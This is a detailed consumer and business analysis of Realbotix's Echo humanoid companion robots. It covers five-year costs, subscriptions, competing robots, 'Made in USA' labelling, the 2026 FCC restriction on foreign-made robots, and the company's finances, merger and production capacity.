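Over five years, an Echo Tabletop would cost $13,149 on the cheapest reported subscription, which allows about 20 minutes of conversation a day, and $23,890 on the most expensive. These totals exclude tax, shipping and repairs. The robot costs far less than the $200,000 full-body robots it is compared with in publicity, but Realbotix was selling talking busts from $10,000 in 2025.

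### What the subscription buys

Plans run from $19.99 to $199 a month and include 10 to 100 hours of conversation, according to MATR, which gives only the two ends of the range. There are probably plans in between. GeekWeek gives the same starting price, and RT en Español also reports that the subscription limits hours. Realbotix's product page from April 2026, six months before the launch, lists no such plans, so the top price and the exact hours still need confirming with the company.

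The top price is plausible because Realbotix charged about the same before. In its FAQ for earlier models, Realbotix required every owner to pay $200 a month for the control app and mentioned no limit on hours. Echo owners who talk little would pay $20 a month, while those who talk a lot would pay about the old price and might get less for it.

Over a 30-day month, 10 hours comes to 20 minutes a day, and 100 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes. A single two-hour conversation would use a fifth of the 10 hours. Kiguel told Koetsier that a robot working as a receptionist or caregiver could run around the clock, but even the largest plan covers only 14% of the month's 720 hours.

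How much conversation the hours allow depends on what Realbotix counts. If they include time the robot spends waiting for an answer, someone who speaks slowly will get less conversation for the same money. Time spent with the digital twin may also count. Buyers may also want to ask what happens when the hours run out, since a companion that stops talking partway through the month would do little to relieve loneliness.

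Owners may also have to pay separately for the language model. Owners of earlier robots could connect an outside model through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Providers usually charge for this based on use. Buyers may want to ask whether the Echo subscription covers those charges or whether they need their own account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### The cost of an hour's conversation

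| | Cheapest plan | Most expensive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $11,950 | $11,950 |
| 60 monthly payments | $1,199 | $11,940 |
| Five-year total | $13,149 | $23,890 |
| Hours included | 600 | 6,000 |
| Cost per hour | About $22 | About $4 |

Both plans charge about $2 per hour of conversation, so the larger plan offers no bulk discount. The total cost per hour falls from $22 to $4 only because the owner spreads the robot's price over ten times as many hours. On the most expensive plan, five years of subscription costs almost exactly as much as the robot.

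These hourly figures apply only if the owner uses the full allowance every month. Someone who pays for 100 hours a month but talks for half an hour a day would use 900 hours in five years, at nearly $27 an hour. If Realbotix offered a 15-hour plan at the same $2 rate, that person would pay about $15 an hour.

These estimates are also based on the robot and its software lasting five years. If either lasted only three, the cost per hour would rise to about $35 on the cheapest plan and $5 on the most expensive. If the $199 reservation fee turns out to be separate from the purchase price, every total goes up by that amount.

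### Tax, shipping and repairs

Sales tax depends on where the buyer lives. At 8% it would add $956 to the price, while a buyer in Montana, which has no general sales tax, would pay none. Shipping should be a smaller expense because the robot weighs 11.3 kg.

Repairs could cost much more. The terms for Echo may differ, but the older FAQ says earlier robots came with a 12-month warranty against manufacturing defects. Realbotix paid for shipping and technicians' travel only for the first six months, and after a year owners paid for parts, repairs and shipping themselves. The FAQ also says that some of the smaller motors, including those in the head, may need replacing from time to time. Realbotix does all repairs itself, so an owner could not easily shop around.

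Realbotix also sold an optional maintenance plan for busts at $1,200 a year. If it offered Echo Tabletop owners the same plan, four years of coverage after the warranty would add $4,800, bringing the five-year total to $17,949 on the cheapest subscription.

The FAQ is inconsistent about what the $1,200 bought. In one passage, Realbotix covers all repair costs and the owner pays for shipping. In another, the plan after the first year consists of software updates, customer support and remote help with minor problems, and the owner is responsible for repairs. An Echo buyer offered a similar plan would need to ask whether it includes a replacement motor.

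### How large the price cut is

The introduction to Koetsier's interview presents the Echo prices as a major reduction from "around $200,000." That was realistic for a customised full-body robot. In April 2025 Realbotix's home page, *Robots for human interaction*, listed full-bodied robots from $175,000 and custom characters for at least $20,000 extra. But the same page listed a bust from $10,000, and Echo Tabletop is much closer to the bust than to a full-body robot.

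Prices then moved both up and down. By August 2026 Realbotix was planning prices close to those it announced in October, according to *Realbotix (XBOT.F) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) from Quartr, an investor information service.

| Date | Bust or tabletop torso | Full-body robot | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | From $10,000 | From $175,000 | Realbotix |
| January 2026 | From $20,000 | From $95,000 | heise online |
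| February 2026 | From $20,000 | Up to $125,000 | Mitchell |
| August 2026 (planned) | $12,000 | $55,000 | Quartr |
| October 2026 (launch) | $11,950 | $59,950 | GeekWeek |
| November 2026 | $11,950 | $49,950 | Koetsier |

Echo Tabletop costs 40% less than the $20,000 product of early 2026, but about 20% more than the starting price in 2025. It is also 20% cheaper than the B-Series bust, which RobotShop lists at $15,000 including US tariffs. Starting prices are minimums, so many buyers of the older busts probably paid more than these figures.

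Echo Tabletop adds a torso to the bust's head and neck, but no extra movement. Bust buyers could order a custom face instead of choosing from four characters, and RobotShop advertises a future upgrade to a full body. Mitchell calls the $20,000 product a "robotic torso" and compares it to a tabletop concierge, while heise online calls it a bust. They gave the same price a month apart, so they were very likely describing the same machine. It was almost certainly not the desktop version of the older modular robot, which had motorised arms and belonged to a range that started at $135,000.

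Whether the price includes vision could affect the comparison more than any of this. An earlier $20,000 bust would have cost around $45,000 with the $25,000 vision system. If Echo Tabletop comes with Vinci at no extra charge, a comparable robot now costs nearly three-quarters less. If Vinci costs extra, the saving may be much smaller.

With five years of the old $200 monthly subscription, a $20,000 bust cost $32,000. Over the same period, Echo Tabletop costs 25% less than that on the most expensive plan and 59% less on the cheapest. On the cheapest plan, it also costs 40% less than the $10,000 bust of 2025, which would have cost $22,000 with the old subscription. For people who want short conversations, the lower monthly fee is the clearest improvement.

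The full-body robot costs $59,950, about a third of the 2025 starting price and 37% less than the cheapest complete robot in January 2026. It is also a simpler machine, with no motorised base and 39 degrees of freedom, compared with 44 in the full-body Aria that Realbotix showed in January. Much of the saving probably comes from making four standard characters instead of building each robot to order.

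### Which price applies to Echo Full Body

One of the three prices for Echo Full Body, $55,000, was the company's plan in August, two months before the launch. The company settled on $59,950 instead. Over the same period, the tabletop price fell only slightly, from $12,000 to $11,950.

The $49,950 in Koetsier's introduction could be a price cut or a mistake. If Realbotix cut the price, it probably did so after 12 November, when RT en Español was still giving $59,950, though RT may only have been repeating launch figures. Until the company confirms the price, $59,950 is the safer figure to budget for. Someone who reserved at the higher price would have good reason to ask for the lower one.

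### Other robots a household could order

Few of the home robots that went on sale in 2026 do the same job as Echo Tabletop. Most of the cheaper ones do housework, and the robot most like Echo comes from China.

That robot is the U1, from the Chinese company UBTech. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026), a 1 July report from the news agency AFP, quotes the promise that it "will love you unconditionally." This is a stronger emotional pitch than Kiguel's. The U1's upper-body version, called Lite, is the closest match to Echo Tabletop in form. The U1 went on sale about four months before Echo, but that doesn't show that any have reached customers' homes. An American buyer would need to know the full price with shipping and duties, who would repair the robot, and whether US limits on importing Chinese robots allow the purchase.

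1X's Neo costs $20,000 to buy. Merritt also gives a rental price of $499 a month with a six-month minimum. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the purchase price includes a three-year warranty and that buyers don't need a subscription. Over five years, a Neo would therefore cost less than an Echo Tabletop on the most expensive plan. Renting a Neo costs more than buying one after about 40 months, but a household could try living with a robot for six months for $2,994, a quarter of the price of an Echo Tabletop.

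Neo is a poor alternative for someone who mainly wants a face to talk to. It also still depends on a remote human operator for difficult chores, and some people would be uncomfortable with a stranger looking around their home through its cameras.

Buyers reserve a Neo with a $200 deposit, about the same as Realbotix's reservation fee, but 1X is clearer about refunds. Under 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS*, a customer can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after the company sends an invitation to order. After that, the deposit is not refundable, even if the customer never orders. 1X does not promise when it will send the invitation, so it could hold the deposit for a long time unless the customer cancels.

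Neo deliveries may have begun, but the evidence is thin. SlashGear reported that 1X expected to start delivering in the United States in 2026, beginning with customers who had paid in full. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026), a consumer guide updated in October, says Neo "ships to US homes." That could mean that customers have received robots or only that 1X accepts orders from American addresses. A review by a paying customer would be more convincing.

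Two robots cost less than Echo Tabletop. Weave's Isaac 1 costs $8,000 and has a wheeled base and two arms for handling clothes, bedding and clutter, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. Weave says its earlier laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, has worked for more than 2,000 hours in the field. That is a modest record, since 2,000 hours is less than three months of continuous running for one machine, but Echo has no comparable record yet. A San Francisco start-up introduced an even cheaper home robot, Flourish 1, in September. Koetsier (2026), in *This $3,555 Humanoid Robot Is Slow, Basic, Cheap. Mission Accomplished*, treats its simplicity as the point of the design. These prices show that a robot can have arms and wheels and still cost less than Echo Tabletop, where much of the price is for the lifelike face.

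### A companion without a human face

ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, is closer to Echo in purpose than any of the housework robots. It is a small tabletop robot for older people that talks, gives reminders and suggests activities, with a lamp-like moving head and a screen instead of a human face. IEEE Spectrum's *ElliQ a social home robot for older adults now available for preorder*, from January 2019, gives the original price as $1,500 plus $35 to $50 a month, with the first $600 of subscription fees waived. On those terms, five years would have cost $3,000 to $3,900, less than a third of the lowest total for Echo Tabletop. The terms have since changed.

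IEEE Spectrum was more optimistic about ElliQ than about other social robots because it had a specific audience and a fairly specific task. Intuition Robotics also called it a "sidekick" rather than a friend or family member. Echo has a much broader list of uses, so it is harder for a buyer to judge whether it has done its job.

Delivery dates can also slip. ElliQ's maker expected to ship pre-orders in the summer of 2019, but the robot did not go on general sale until 2022. It did eventually reach a fair number of users, and it has by far the strongest delivery record of the companion robots here. In 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging announced a programme to place it with more than 800 older residents.

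| Product | Main use | Starting cost | Monthly cost | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Tabletop | Conversation, with a human face | $11,950 | $19.99 to $199 | $13,149 to $23,890 |
| Neo, bought | Household chores | $20,000 | None | $20,000 |
| Neo, rented | Household chores | None | $499 | $29,940 |
| ElliQ, on its 2019 terms | Conversation and reminders for older people | $1,500 | $35 to $50 | $3,000 to $3,900 |
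| Digital twin tutor | Lessons on a screen | None | $5 | $300 |
| ChatGPT Plus, at its 2023 price | General conversation on a phone or computer | None | $20 | $1,200 |

The last two rows show what software costs without a robot. Kiguel's $5 tutor is the cheapest Realbotix product, but it is for students, and a companion for adults could cost more. In January 2026, heise online reported that Realbotix was developing such companions, AI characters that people could subscribe to on any device without owning a robot.

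The cheapest Echo plan costs almost exactly as much per month as ChatGPT Plus did when OpenAI introduced it in 2023, at $20. An Echo owner also pays $11,950 for the body. That difference is large enough that buyers should want good evidence that a physical body relieves loneliness better than a voice on a phone.

Buyers can try the cheaper option first, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have free versions. Someone considering an Echo for a parent could set up one of these chatbots on a tablet, give it a name and a personality, and see whether the parent still talks to it after a month. Tracking the minutes of conversation would also show which Echo plan the parent would need.

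## In what sense is it made in the United States, and why does that matter?

Realbotix manufactures in Las Vegas "with 85% American-made components," according to Koetsier's introduction to his November interview with Kiguel. The Las Vegas manufacturing is easy to believe, but the 85% is harder to interpret because it could refer to the number of parts, their cost or their weight. Which of these it means affects what Realbotix may tell customers under consumer protection rules. It could also matter under a 2026 rule that keeps many new foreign-made robots out of the American market.

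### What the 85% could measure

In January 2024 the Las Vegas Review-Journal photographed the head assembler, Tim Johns, working on a robot head in Realbotix's Las Vegas workshop. The newspaper also reported that a robot usually took two or three months to make, which suggests much more than assembling an imported kit. Those were earlier models, and Realbotix has since moved to new premises in Nevada. It plans to produce Echo at scale only in 2027, so it is not yet clear how much of that work will happen there.

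Koetsier doesn't say in the introduction what the 85% measures. The hypothetical robot below, which weighs the same as Echo Tabletop, shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| | American parts | Imported parts | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 170 | 30 | 85% |
| Weight | 9.6 kg | 1.7 kg | 85% |
| Cost | $1,800 | $2,200 | 45% |

In this example, the American parts are the skin, frame, shell and screws, which are numerous and heavy but fairly cheap, and the imported parts are the servos, cameras and circuit boards. Realbotix could truthfully call such a robot 85% American by number or weight, even though more than half the money spent on parts went abroad. The real figure may well refer to cost, which would be impressive.

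Realbotix has not published a parts list for Echo, but the electronics and motors are the parts most likely to be imported. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), robotics adviser Georg Stieler says American robot makers depend on foreign suppliers for parts including actuators, batteries, sensors and rare-earth magnets. China makes more than 90% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, a strong type common in compact motors. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* found that even robot components labelled "Made in USA" rely heavily on foreign inputs, and estimated that an industrial robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China.

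Assembly in Las Vegas therefore doesn't fully protect Realbotix from trade disputes. Elon Musk warned investors in 2025 that Chinese limits on magnet exports would delay Tesla's Optimus robot, as Fortune reported. Echo needs far fewer motors than a walking robot, but it still needs them to move its face.

### "Made in USA" and "assembled in USA"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising to American consumers, allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only for a product that is "all or virtually all" American. The FTC wrote that standard into a labelling rule in 2021, and companies that break it on a label, in a catalogue or online now risk civil penalties. The agency applies the same standard to "Manufactured in USA" and "American-made," according to *FTC Updates “Made in USA” Business Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

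The FTC sets no fixed percentage. Daily Intake, a legal blog, lists three things the FTC considers: the American share of the total cost of parts and processing, how far removed the foreign content is from the finished product, and how important that content is to the product's form or function. An imported servo would therefore count against a claim more than an imported magnet inside an American servo. It would also count more than an imported screw, because servos move Echo's face, and the moving face is its main attraction.

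A qualified claim discloses foreign content, as in "manufactured in the USA with imported parts," an example from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide for manufacturers. "Assembled in the United States" is acceptable without further explanation, even if many parts are foreign, as long as the main assembly takes place there and is substantial. Two or three months of work on each robot would be good evidence that the assembly is substantial.

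On its own, 85% is weak support for an unqualified claim, because 15% is a noticeable amount of foreign content and may include the servos. But the American share of the total cost could be higher, because the FTC also counts processing. Suppose the parts cost $4,000, of which $600 is foreign, and assembly in Las Vegas adds $2,000. The foreign share of the total is then 10%. Whether that is "virtually all" American would still depend on which parts the $600 paid for.

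"Made in Las Vegas with 85% American-made components" is a qualified claim, which is much easier to defend than an unqualified one. Realbotix would still need evidence for the number. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Updates Made in the USA Guidance*, a company must be able to show that the parts it calls domestic are "all or virtually all" American, so a circuit board soldered in Nevada from Taiwanese chips might not count toward the 85%.

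Realbotix's August 2026 results release used the phrase "Manufactured in the United States" without qualification. The phrase appeared in the standard company description at the end of the release, not on a label on Echo. The FTC would judge it in context and on cost records that only the company has. Those records could support the claim, so the 85% figure doesn't establish a violation. The FTC's rules govern sellers, not journalists, so they don't cover press headlines that call Echo "US-made."

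The wording may matter more now that Realbotix sells directly to individuals. *Why a Consumer Robot Can't Be Made in the USA … Yet*, a post by the American manufacturer SuperDroid Robots, argues that consumer robots usually need a qualified label, while business buyers follow trade and contract rules that are easier to satisfy. SuperDroid sells robots to businesses itself, but its advice on consumer labels is consistent with the FTC's standard. Someone considering an Echo can most safely read the claim as "assembled in Las Vegas, mostly from American parts."

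### The rule on foreign-made robots

In the same August release, Realbotix told investors that new federal restrictions "effectively prohibit the importation and sale of these competing Chinese platforms." It was referring to lifelike humanoids from UBTech, the Chinese maker of the U1.

The restrictions come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, including devices that use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security. Under a 2019 law, it must list whatever the national security agencies direct it to. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination on foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices." The FCC (2026) added them to the list the next day, in Public Notice DA 26-786.

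New models on the list can't receive FCC authorisation. Most electronic devices need that authorisation before a company can import, advertise or sell them in the United States, so the listing effectively bans new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the listing doesn't affect robots people already own or federal government purchases.

The full definition, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, covers more than humanoid and four-legged robots. A robot falls under it if it meets all of these conditions:

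- It is a mobile machine capable of locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation or movement on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator, by following commands or responding to its sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 lb (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as movement or data collection.

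The FCC has confirmed that the definition of advanced robotic devices includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The definition excludes medical devices, several kinds of vehicle and aircraft, and fixed robots for industrial or medical use.

Producers can apply to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, for a "Conditional Approval" that exempts a particular robot. They must apply by 1 January 2028 and submit a parts list, details of their owners and a plan for manufacturing in the United States. On 9 September the FCC announced approvals for four lawn mowers from Husqvarna, a Swedish company (Vacuum Wars, 2026). A Chinese maker of humanoids with cameras would probably have a harder time, partly because applicants must disclose any foreign government ownership or influence.

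Models that the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale. A waiver also allows them to receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, but it doesn't cover hardware changes. The exemption depends on the date of authorisation. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot that was in stock on 28 July but had no authorisation isn't exempt.

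| Type of robot | Can a company sell it in the United States? |
|---|---|
| Foreign-produced mobile model, authorised before 28 July 2026 | Yes |
| New foreign-produced mobile model | Only with Conditional Approval |
| New mobile model that counts as American-made | Yes, with ordinary FCC authorisation where required |
| Robot that cannot move around | Probably, though the definition leaves some doubt |

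### How foreign parts count

The rule doesn't ban foreign components sold on their own, so Realbotix can still import servos. But foreign parts count when the government decides whether a finished robot is "foreign-produced." To avoid that label, a company must manufacture the robot in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. Sidley and Steptoe both say the threshold rises to 75% in 2029. K&L Gates gives 70%, but Sidley cites the procurement regulation that contains the test.

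The ban depends on where a robot and its parts are made, not on the company's nationality. It covers an American firm that builds its robots in China, while a Chinese firm could avoid it by building in the United States with enough American parts. Parts from allied countries count as foreign.

If the 85% refers to cost and follows the government's method, Realbotix would pass easily, even in 2029. The hypothetical robot with 45% American content by cost would fail. Matic, which assembles robot vacuums in California, doesn't reach 65%, according to Techlicious. By comparison, 85% is remarkably high for a product full of motors and electronics, although a large, labour-intensive silicone skin could account for some of the difference. Echo Tabletop may not need to pass, because it can't move around.

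A separate FCC order from 22 July does cover components directly. K&L Gates explains that the FCC will refuse to authorise new devices containing "logic-bearing" hardware, roughly parts that process information, from companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. The order applies wherever the device is made, so Realbotix would have to avoid such parts too.

### Security reasons and objections

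In its determination, the government warns that hostile actors could take control of foreign-made robots or use them to watch Americans. It also warns against depending on foreign suppliers. K&L Gates summarises the incidents the government cites. A flaw discovered in early 2026 gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps of homes. In September 2025, researchers publicised an attack that could take over a robot made by Unitree, a large Chinese company, and search for others nearby. An April 2025 report described a possible built-in backdoor in foreign four-legged robots.

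These are good reasons to worry about a robot with a camera in someone's living room, but weaker reasons to judge it by where its parts come from. Careless programmers in Nevada and Shenzhen can leave the same kinds of flaws, and the rule doesn't require an American-made robot to pass a security test. The case for a rule based on origin is stronger if the worry is deliberate spying. Robert Little, a business development adviser interviewed by Demaitre, pointed to the Chinese government's authority over companies operating in China.

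Koetsier (2026), in *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban*, found the industry sharply divided. Gavin Kenneally, head of Ghost Robotics, called spyware on Chinese robots in the United States "an active fact." Samuel Reeves, head of FORT Robotics, objected that the rule needlessly hurts allies. Research by the company OpenMind suggests that prices could triple, raising the price of a $50,000 robot to $150,000. The market research firm IDC expects the rule to reduce American humanoid volumes by 41% in 2027 and 58% in 2030. These forecasts were made within weeks of the announcement, so their direction is more credible than the exact numbers.

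Stieler warned that start-ups and researchers would lose access to cheap Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. The FCC has proposed going further by cutting the number of foreign robots a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40. Stieler also cited drones, where years of restrictions on Chinese products have not produced a competitive American maker for the mass market. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), China's Foreign Ministry also objected, warning that protectionism would only hurt the United States.

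The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the rule, regards it primarily as a security measure but also welcomes the "protected commercial market" it says the rule creates for American manufacturers. Realbotix described the same benefit to its investors.

### How much protection Realbotix gets

The rule gives Realbotix partial protection from much larger Chinese competitors. About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and Unitree and another Chinese company, AGIBOT, each accounted for more than 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). Realbotix plans a first run of 250. An analyst quoted in the same article expects the rule to protect American developers from "potential price competition." That competition was still largely potential because most Chinese humanoid makers had not yet entered the American market.

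Companies already selling robots in the United States can continue for a while. Unitree says its main existing products remain authorised, according to *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Unitree's robots have little in common with Echo, so UBTech's U1 is the more important case. UBTech opened pre-orders for it in June, according to *China’s UBTECH Opens Preorders for Lifelike Humanoid Robot Companions* (eWeek, 2026). If UBTech obtained FCC authorisation for the U1 before 28 July, it can still sell that model in the United States. The FCC's public database of authorisations would show whether it did.

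Realbotix's claim is least certain for the U1 Lite, the upper-body version that most resembles Echo Tabletop. A torso that stays on a table doesn't seem to be a "mobile device," so the ban may not apply to it. But the definition names humanoid robots, and its exclusion for fixed robots refers to industrial or medical use, not companionship. If the FCC decides that stationary torsos fall outside the rule, Realbotix will have little protection for the product it expects to sell the most.

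Rivals can also move production. RoboStore, a leading American distributor of Unitree's robots, plans to build its own robots on Long Island, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). The rule also doesn't cover companion apps, which compete for many of the same lonely customers at a small fraction of the price.

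## Can Realbotix deliver, and what does a buyer risk?

Realbotix has no record of building robots at the rate its plans for 2027 require. To ship 250 Echo robots in the second half of that year, it would have to build them nearly seven times as fast as it planned to build robots in spring 2026. The group was losing more than half a million dollars a month in mid-2026, and by autumn it was borrowing from the company it hopes to merge with. It may still deliver, since four standard characters should be much easier to build than custom robots. A buyer risks little by paying only the $199 reservation fee, but could lose most of an $11,950 payment made months before delivery.

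### From RealDoll to two subsidiaries

RealDoll has made life-sized sex dolls for nearly three decades. Brownell (2026), in *Toronto’s Realbotix is splitting its adult and family-friendly robot businesses*, traces Realbotix back to Simulacra, the Las Vegas business behind the dolls. In 2016, Simulacra turned to robots that could talk and move, and in 2018 it announced an AI-powered RealDoll, according to Futurism's *Hard Shell Robot Taco*.

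According to Mitchell, its founder, Matt McMullen, needed money for this work, and Andrew Kiguel had some through Tokens.com, a Toronto cryptocurrency company. Tokens.com bought Simulacra in April 2024 and renamed itself Realbotix Corp. a month later, according to Gizmodo's *One Conglomerate Wants to Sell You a School Teacher, a Friend*, though Mitchell dates the purchase to July. Brownell (2026), in *New York school pauses classroom robot pilot with Toronto’s Realbotix*, gives the price as $16.7 million. This is probably in Canadian dollars (about US$12 million), because the same article writes "US$" before an American price.

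Realbotix LLC was already a Simulacra subsidiary, alongside Abyss Creations, the maker of RealDoll. The new owners wanted to use Simulacra's skill with lifelike figures and synthetic skin to make robots for healthcare, education and theme parks. In February 2026 they announced they would split the robot and adult businesses into separate public companies. Sue Ennis took charge of the adult business, Intima LLC, in March, according to Fullerton. McMullen, who started the robot work and was once Realbotix's chief operating officer, is now Intima's chief creative officer, so he is no longer on the team that builds Echo.

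### The July statement and the disputed reports

Realbotix lost some goodwill, and perhaps a sale, in July 2026 because of its connection with RealDoll. A school district in Salamanca, in rural New York, had agreed to buy a stationary full-size robot called Sally for $57,590, marked down from $95,000. The state teachers' union objected that a company associated with sex dolls "has no business in our classrooms," and parents worried about privacy. Marcelo (2026) reported in *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher* that the district put the project on hold.

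That same month Realbotix issued its statement that the two subsidiaries share no employees, products or technology, and that Realbotix LLC had recruited all its staff in the previous two years. The company also said it had hired lawyers to deal with "inaccurate and misleading media reports" and would pursue outlets that kept publishing false information. It did not name the outlets or list their errors.

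Two sites that covered Sally published corrections in the week of the statement, and their articles were probably among the disputed reports. Gizmodo had wrongly written that Simulacra "is now known as Abyss Creations," when Simulacra had owned both Abyss and Realbotix LLC. An older web address for the Gizmodo article contains the words "your child's next teacher could be a sex robot," which may have been the original headline. Such a headline would have been a much more damaging error, because Sally is not a sex robot. TechSpot updated its article after Realbotix contacted it to explain that Sally would run on a closed system, without facial recognition or recording.

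One parent company owns both businesses. Realbotix confirms this, and neither site withdrew the claim. Humanoid.guide's *Realbotix school humanoid pilot draws New York backlash*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian, reports that Realbotix denied "ties to the sex doll company." The denial is too broad if it refers to ownership, but reasonable if it refers to staff and production.

The businesses also share some technical history. One of the three patents that Mitchell lists for Realbotix covers a doll head with magnets for adjusting the shape of the face. The July statement describes how the subsidiaries operate now, so an old patent doesn't contradict it, as long as Realbotix LLC has the right to use the invention. A parent company normally doesn't have to pay the debts of its limited liability company, so an Echo buyer with a claim against Realbotix LLC probably couldn't collect from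 RealDoll's sales.

### Revenue and losses

The group's latest results, which Realbotix published in August, show that Realbotix LLC earned $184,000 in the nine months to June 2026. Selling 15 Echo Tabletops would bring in about as much.

| | April to June 2026 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Realbotix LLC revenue | $132,000 | $184,000 |
| Intima LLC revenue | $222,000 | $746,000 |
| Group revenue | $354,000 | $932,000 |
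| Group operating expenses | $1,821,000 | $5,330,000 |
| Group loss | $1,695,000 | $2,544,000 |

Realbotix LLC is growing, but it had no revenue in the same nine months a year earlier. It has historically accounted for 65% of the group's operating costs. If that share still holds, it spent about $3.5 million over the nine months, or $19 for every dollar it earned. Many young hardware companies spend heavily before they have a product to sell, and can continue for as long as investors are willing to fund them.

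The nine-month loss makes Realbotix's finances look better than they were because it includes one-off gains from a debt repayment and from selling the Tokens.com web address. The loss from April to June, about $565,000 a month, is a better guide to its running costs. Intima cannot cover this loss. Its revenue fell by about two-thirds from the year before, mainly because it had been filling a backlog of old orders in the earlier period.

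Realbotix has raised money by selling shares, including an offering of up to C$7 million that it announced in October 2025. Its audited accounts for the year ending 30 September 2025 were due in late January 2026, because Canadian rules give companies on its exchange 120 days to file. In mid-February, Realbotix (2026) was still promising shareholders an update on the audit. The company published its next two sets of interim results on time.

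Realbotix's accounts for the year to September 2026 are due by 28 January 2027, about three weeks after CES, and will be worth reading before paying for a robot. They will show how much cash the company had left. Auditors also have to point out any serious doubt about whether a company can keep operating for another year, usually under the heading "going concern." Such a warning is common among small companies with losses and doesn't mean that failure is likely.

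### The merger with Onconetix

Realbotix's main plan for raising more money is to merge Realbotix LLC with Onconetix, a small biotechnology company that works on men's health and cancer. Onconetix is attractive because it is listed on Nasdaq, a US stock exchange. The deal is a reverse takeover, in which a business joins the stock market by merging into a listed company, and the business's owners end up with most of the shares. According to Onconetix, Realbotix Corp. would own 75% to 90% of the combined company, depending on how much cash Onconetix has at closing, and Kiguel would run it.

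The companies would pay for the deal entirely in shares, so it would bring in little new money beyond Onconetix's own cash. The main benefit would come later, because a Nasdaq company could sell shares to American investors more easily than one listed on a small Canadian exchange.

The deal's expected closing date has slipped. In February, Realbotix hoped to close by the end of the third quarter of 2026. In its May results, it expected to close before 31 October, and in August it moved the date to the fourth quarter. The deal needs approval from Onconetix's shareholders and the TSX Venture Exchange, and delays of a few months are not unusual.

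Realbotix LLC signed a loan agreement with Onconetix, its planned merger partner, on 14 September and, in the weeks before the Echo launch, agreed to draw another $500,000. Realbotix calls this a bridge loan, meaning short-term funding until the merger. At the group's mid-2026 rate of spending, $500,000 would last about 25 days. If the merger failed, Realbotix LLC would presumably have to repay the loan just when it had lost its best route to new investors.

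### From six robots a month to 42

On 1 April 2026 Realbotix announced that it planned to deliver 19 robots in March, April and May. The table compares that rate with the company's plans for Echo.

| Plan | Robots | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March to May 2026 | 19 | About 6 |
| First Echo run, shipped July to December 2027 | 250 | 42 |
| 1,000 robots, delivered throughout 2027 | 1,000 | 83 |
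| 1,000 robots, delivered July to December 2027 | 1,000 | 167 |

Even six a month may be too high a starting point. Realbotix reported one completed delivery in April, to a large telecommunications client, and said at the end of May that it was on track with the rest. But it counts revenue only when it delivers a robot, and Realbotix LLC's revenue is too low for 19 ordinary sales. At $20,000 each, the starting price of a bust early that year, 19 robots would have brought in $380,000. Realbotix LLC earned $184,000 over the whole nine months, enough for nine robots, and some of that money came from supporting events.

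Discounts could explain part of the gap, since Salamanca's price was 39% below the list price. Realbotix may also have delivered some robots free for demonstrations, which Kiguel said in May were still a focus. If these don't explain the whole gap, some of the 19 were late. Whatever the explanation, the company probably delivered fewer than six paid-for robots a month, so it needs a more than sevenfold increase.

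Build time matters as much as the number of orders. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in 2024 that a robot took two or three months to make. If an Echo took two months, Realbotix would need about 84 under construction at once to finish 42 a month. At two weeks each, it would need only about 20, which a small workshop could handle.

The staff would also have to work much faster. If ten of the 25 employees assembled robots and each worked 160 hours a month, they would have about 38 hours per robot at 42 robots a month, including testing and correcting faults. That seems achievable for a simple torso, although the full-size robots would take longer. At 167 a month, they would have less than ten hours per robot, and Realbotix would almost certainly need more workers or an outside manufacturer.

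If Realbotix began building in January 2027 and stored the finished robots until July, it would need to make only 21 a month for the first run. But it would have to pay for parts and wages long before the robots shipped.

### The company's case

Realbotix has a reasonable explanation for its slow output so far. Kiguel said in August that its earlier projects "relied on more customized builds" and had used up resources. The company designed the Echo line to be cheaper and easier to manufacture. It can make the same four faces repeatedly, order parts in larger quantities and train staff on a fixed set of steps.

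Nine out of ten robots in the first run are the simpler tabletop model. If Echo Tabletop uses the mechanism of the older B-Series bust, Realbotix has already had time to learn which parts fail.

Realbotix has moved into new premises in Nevada with room to produce more. Its robotics, AI and engineering team grew from eight people to more than 20 in a year. It also says it has robots in use or projects under way with a large telecommunications company, a television show, an education customer and homes for older people. These will give it some experience of supporting robots outside its workshop, though an employee at a business can report a fault more easily than an older person living alone.

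Realbotix cites a report that UBTech, its Chinese rival, sold more than 13,000 lifelike robots in ten days, mostly in Asia. Demand for such robots may be strong, but the figure is weak evidence that Americans will buy Echo, because many of those sales were of a different product in a different market.

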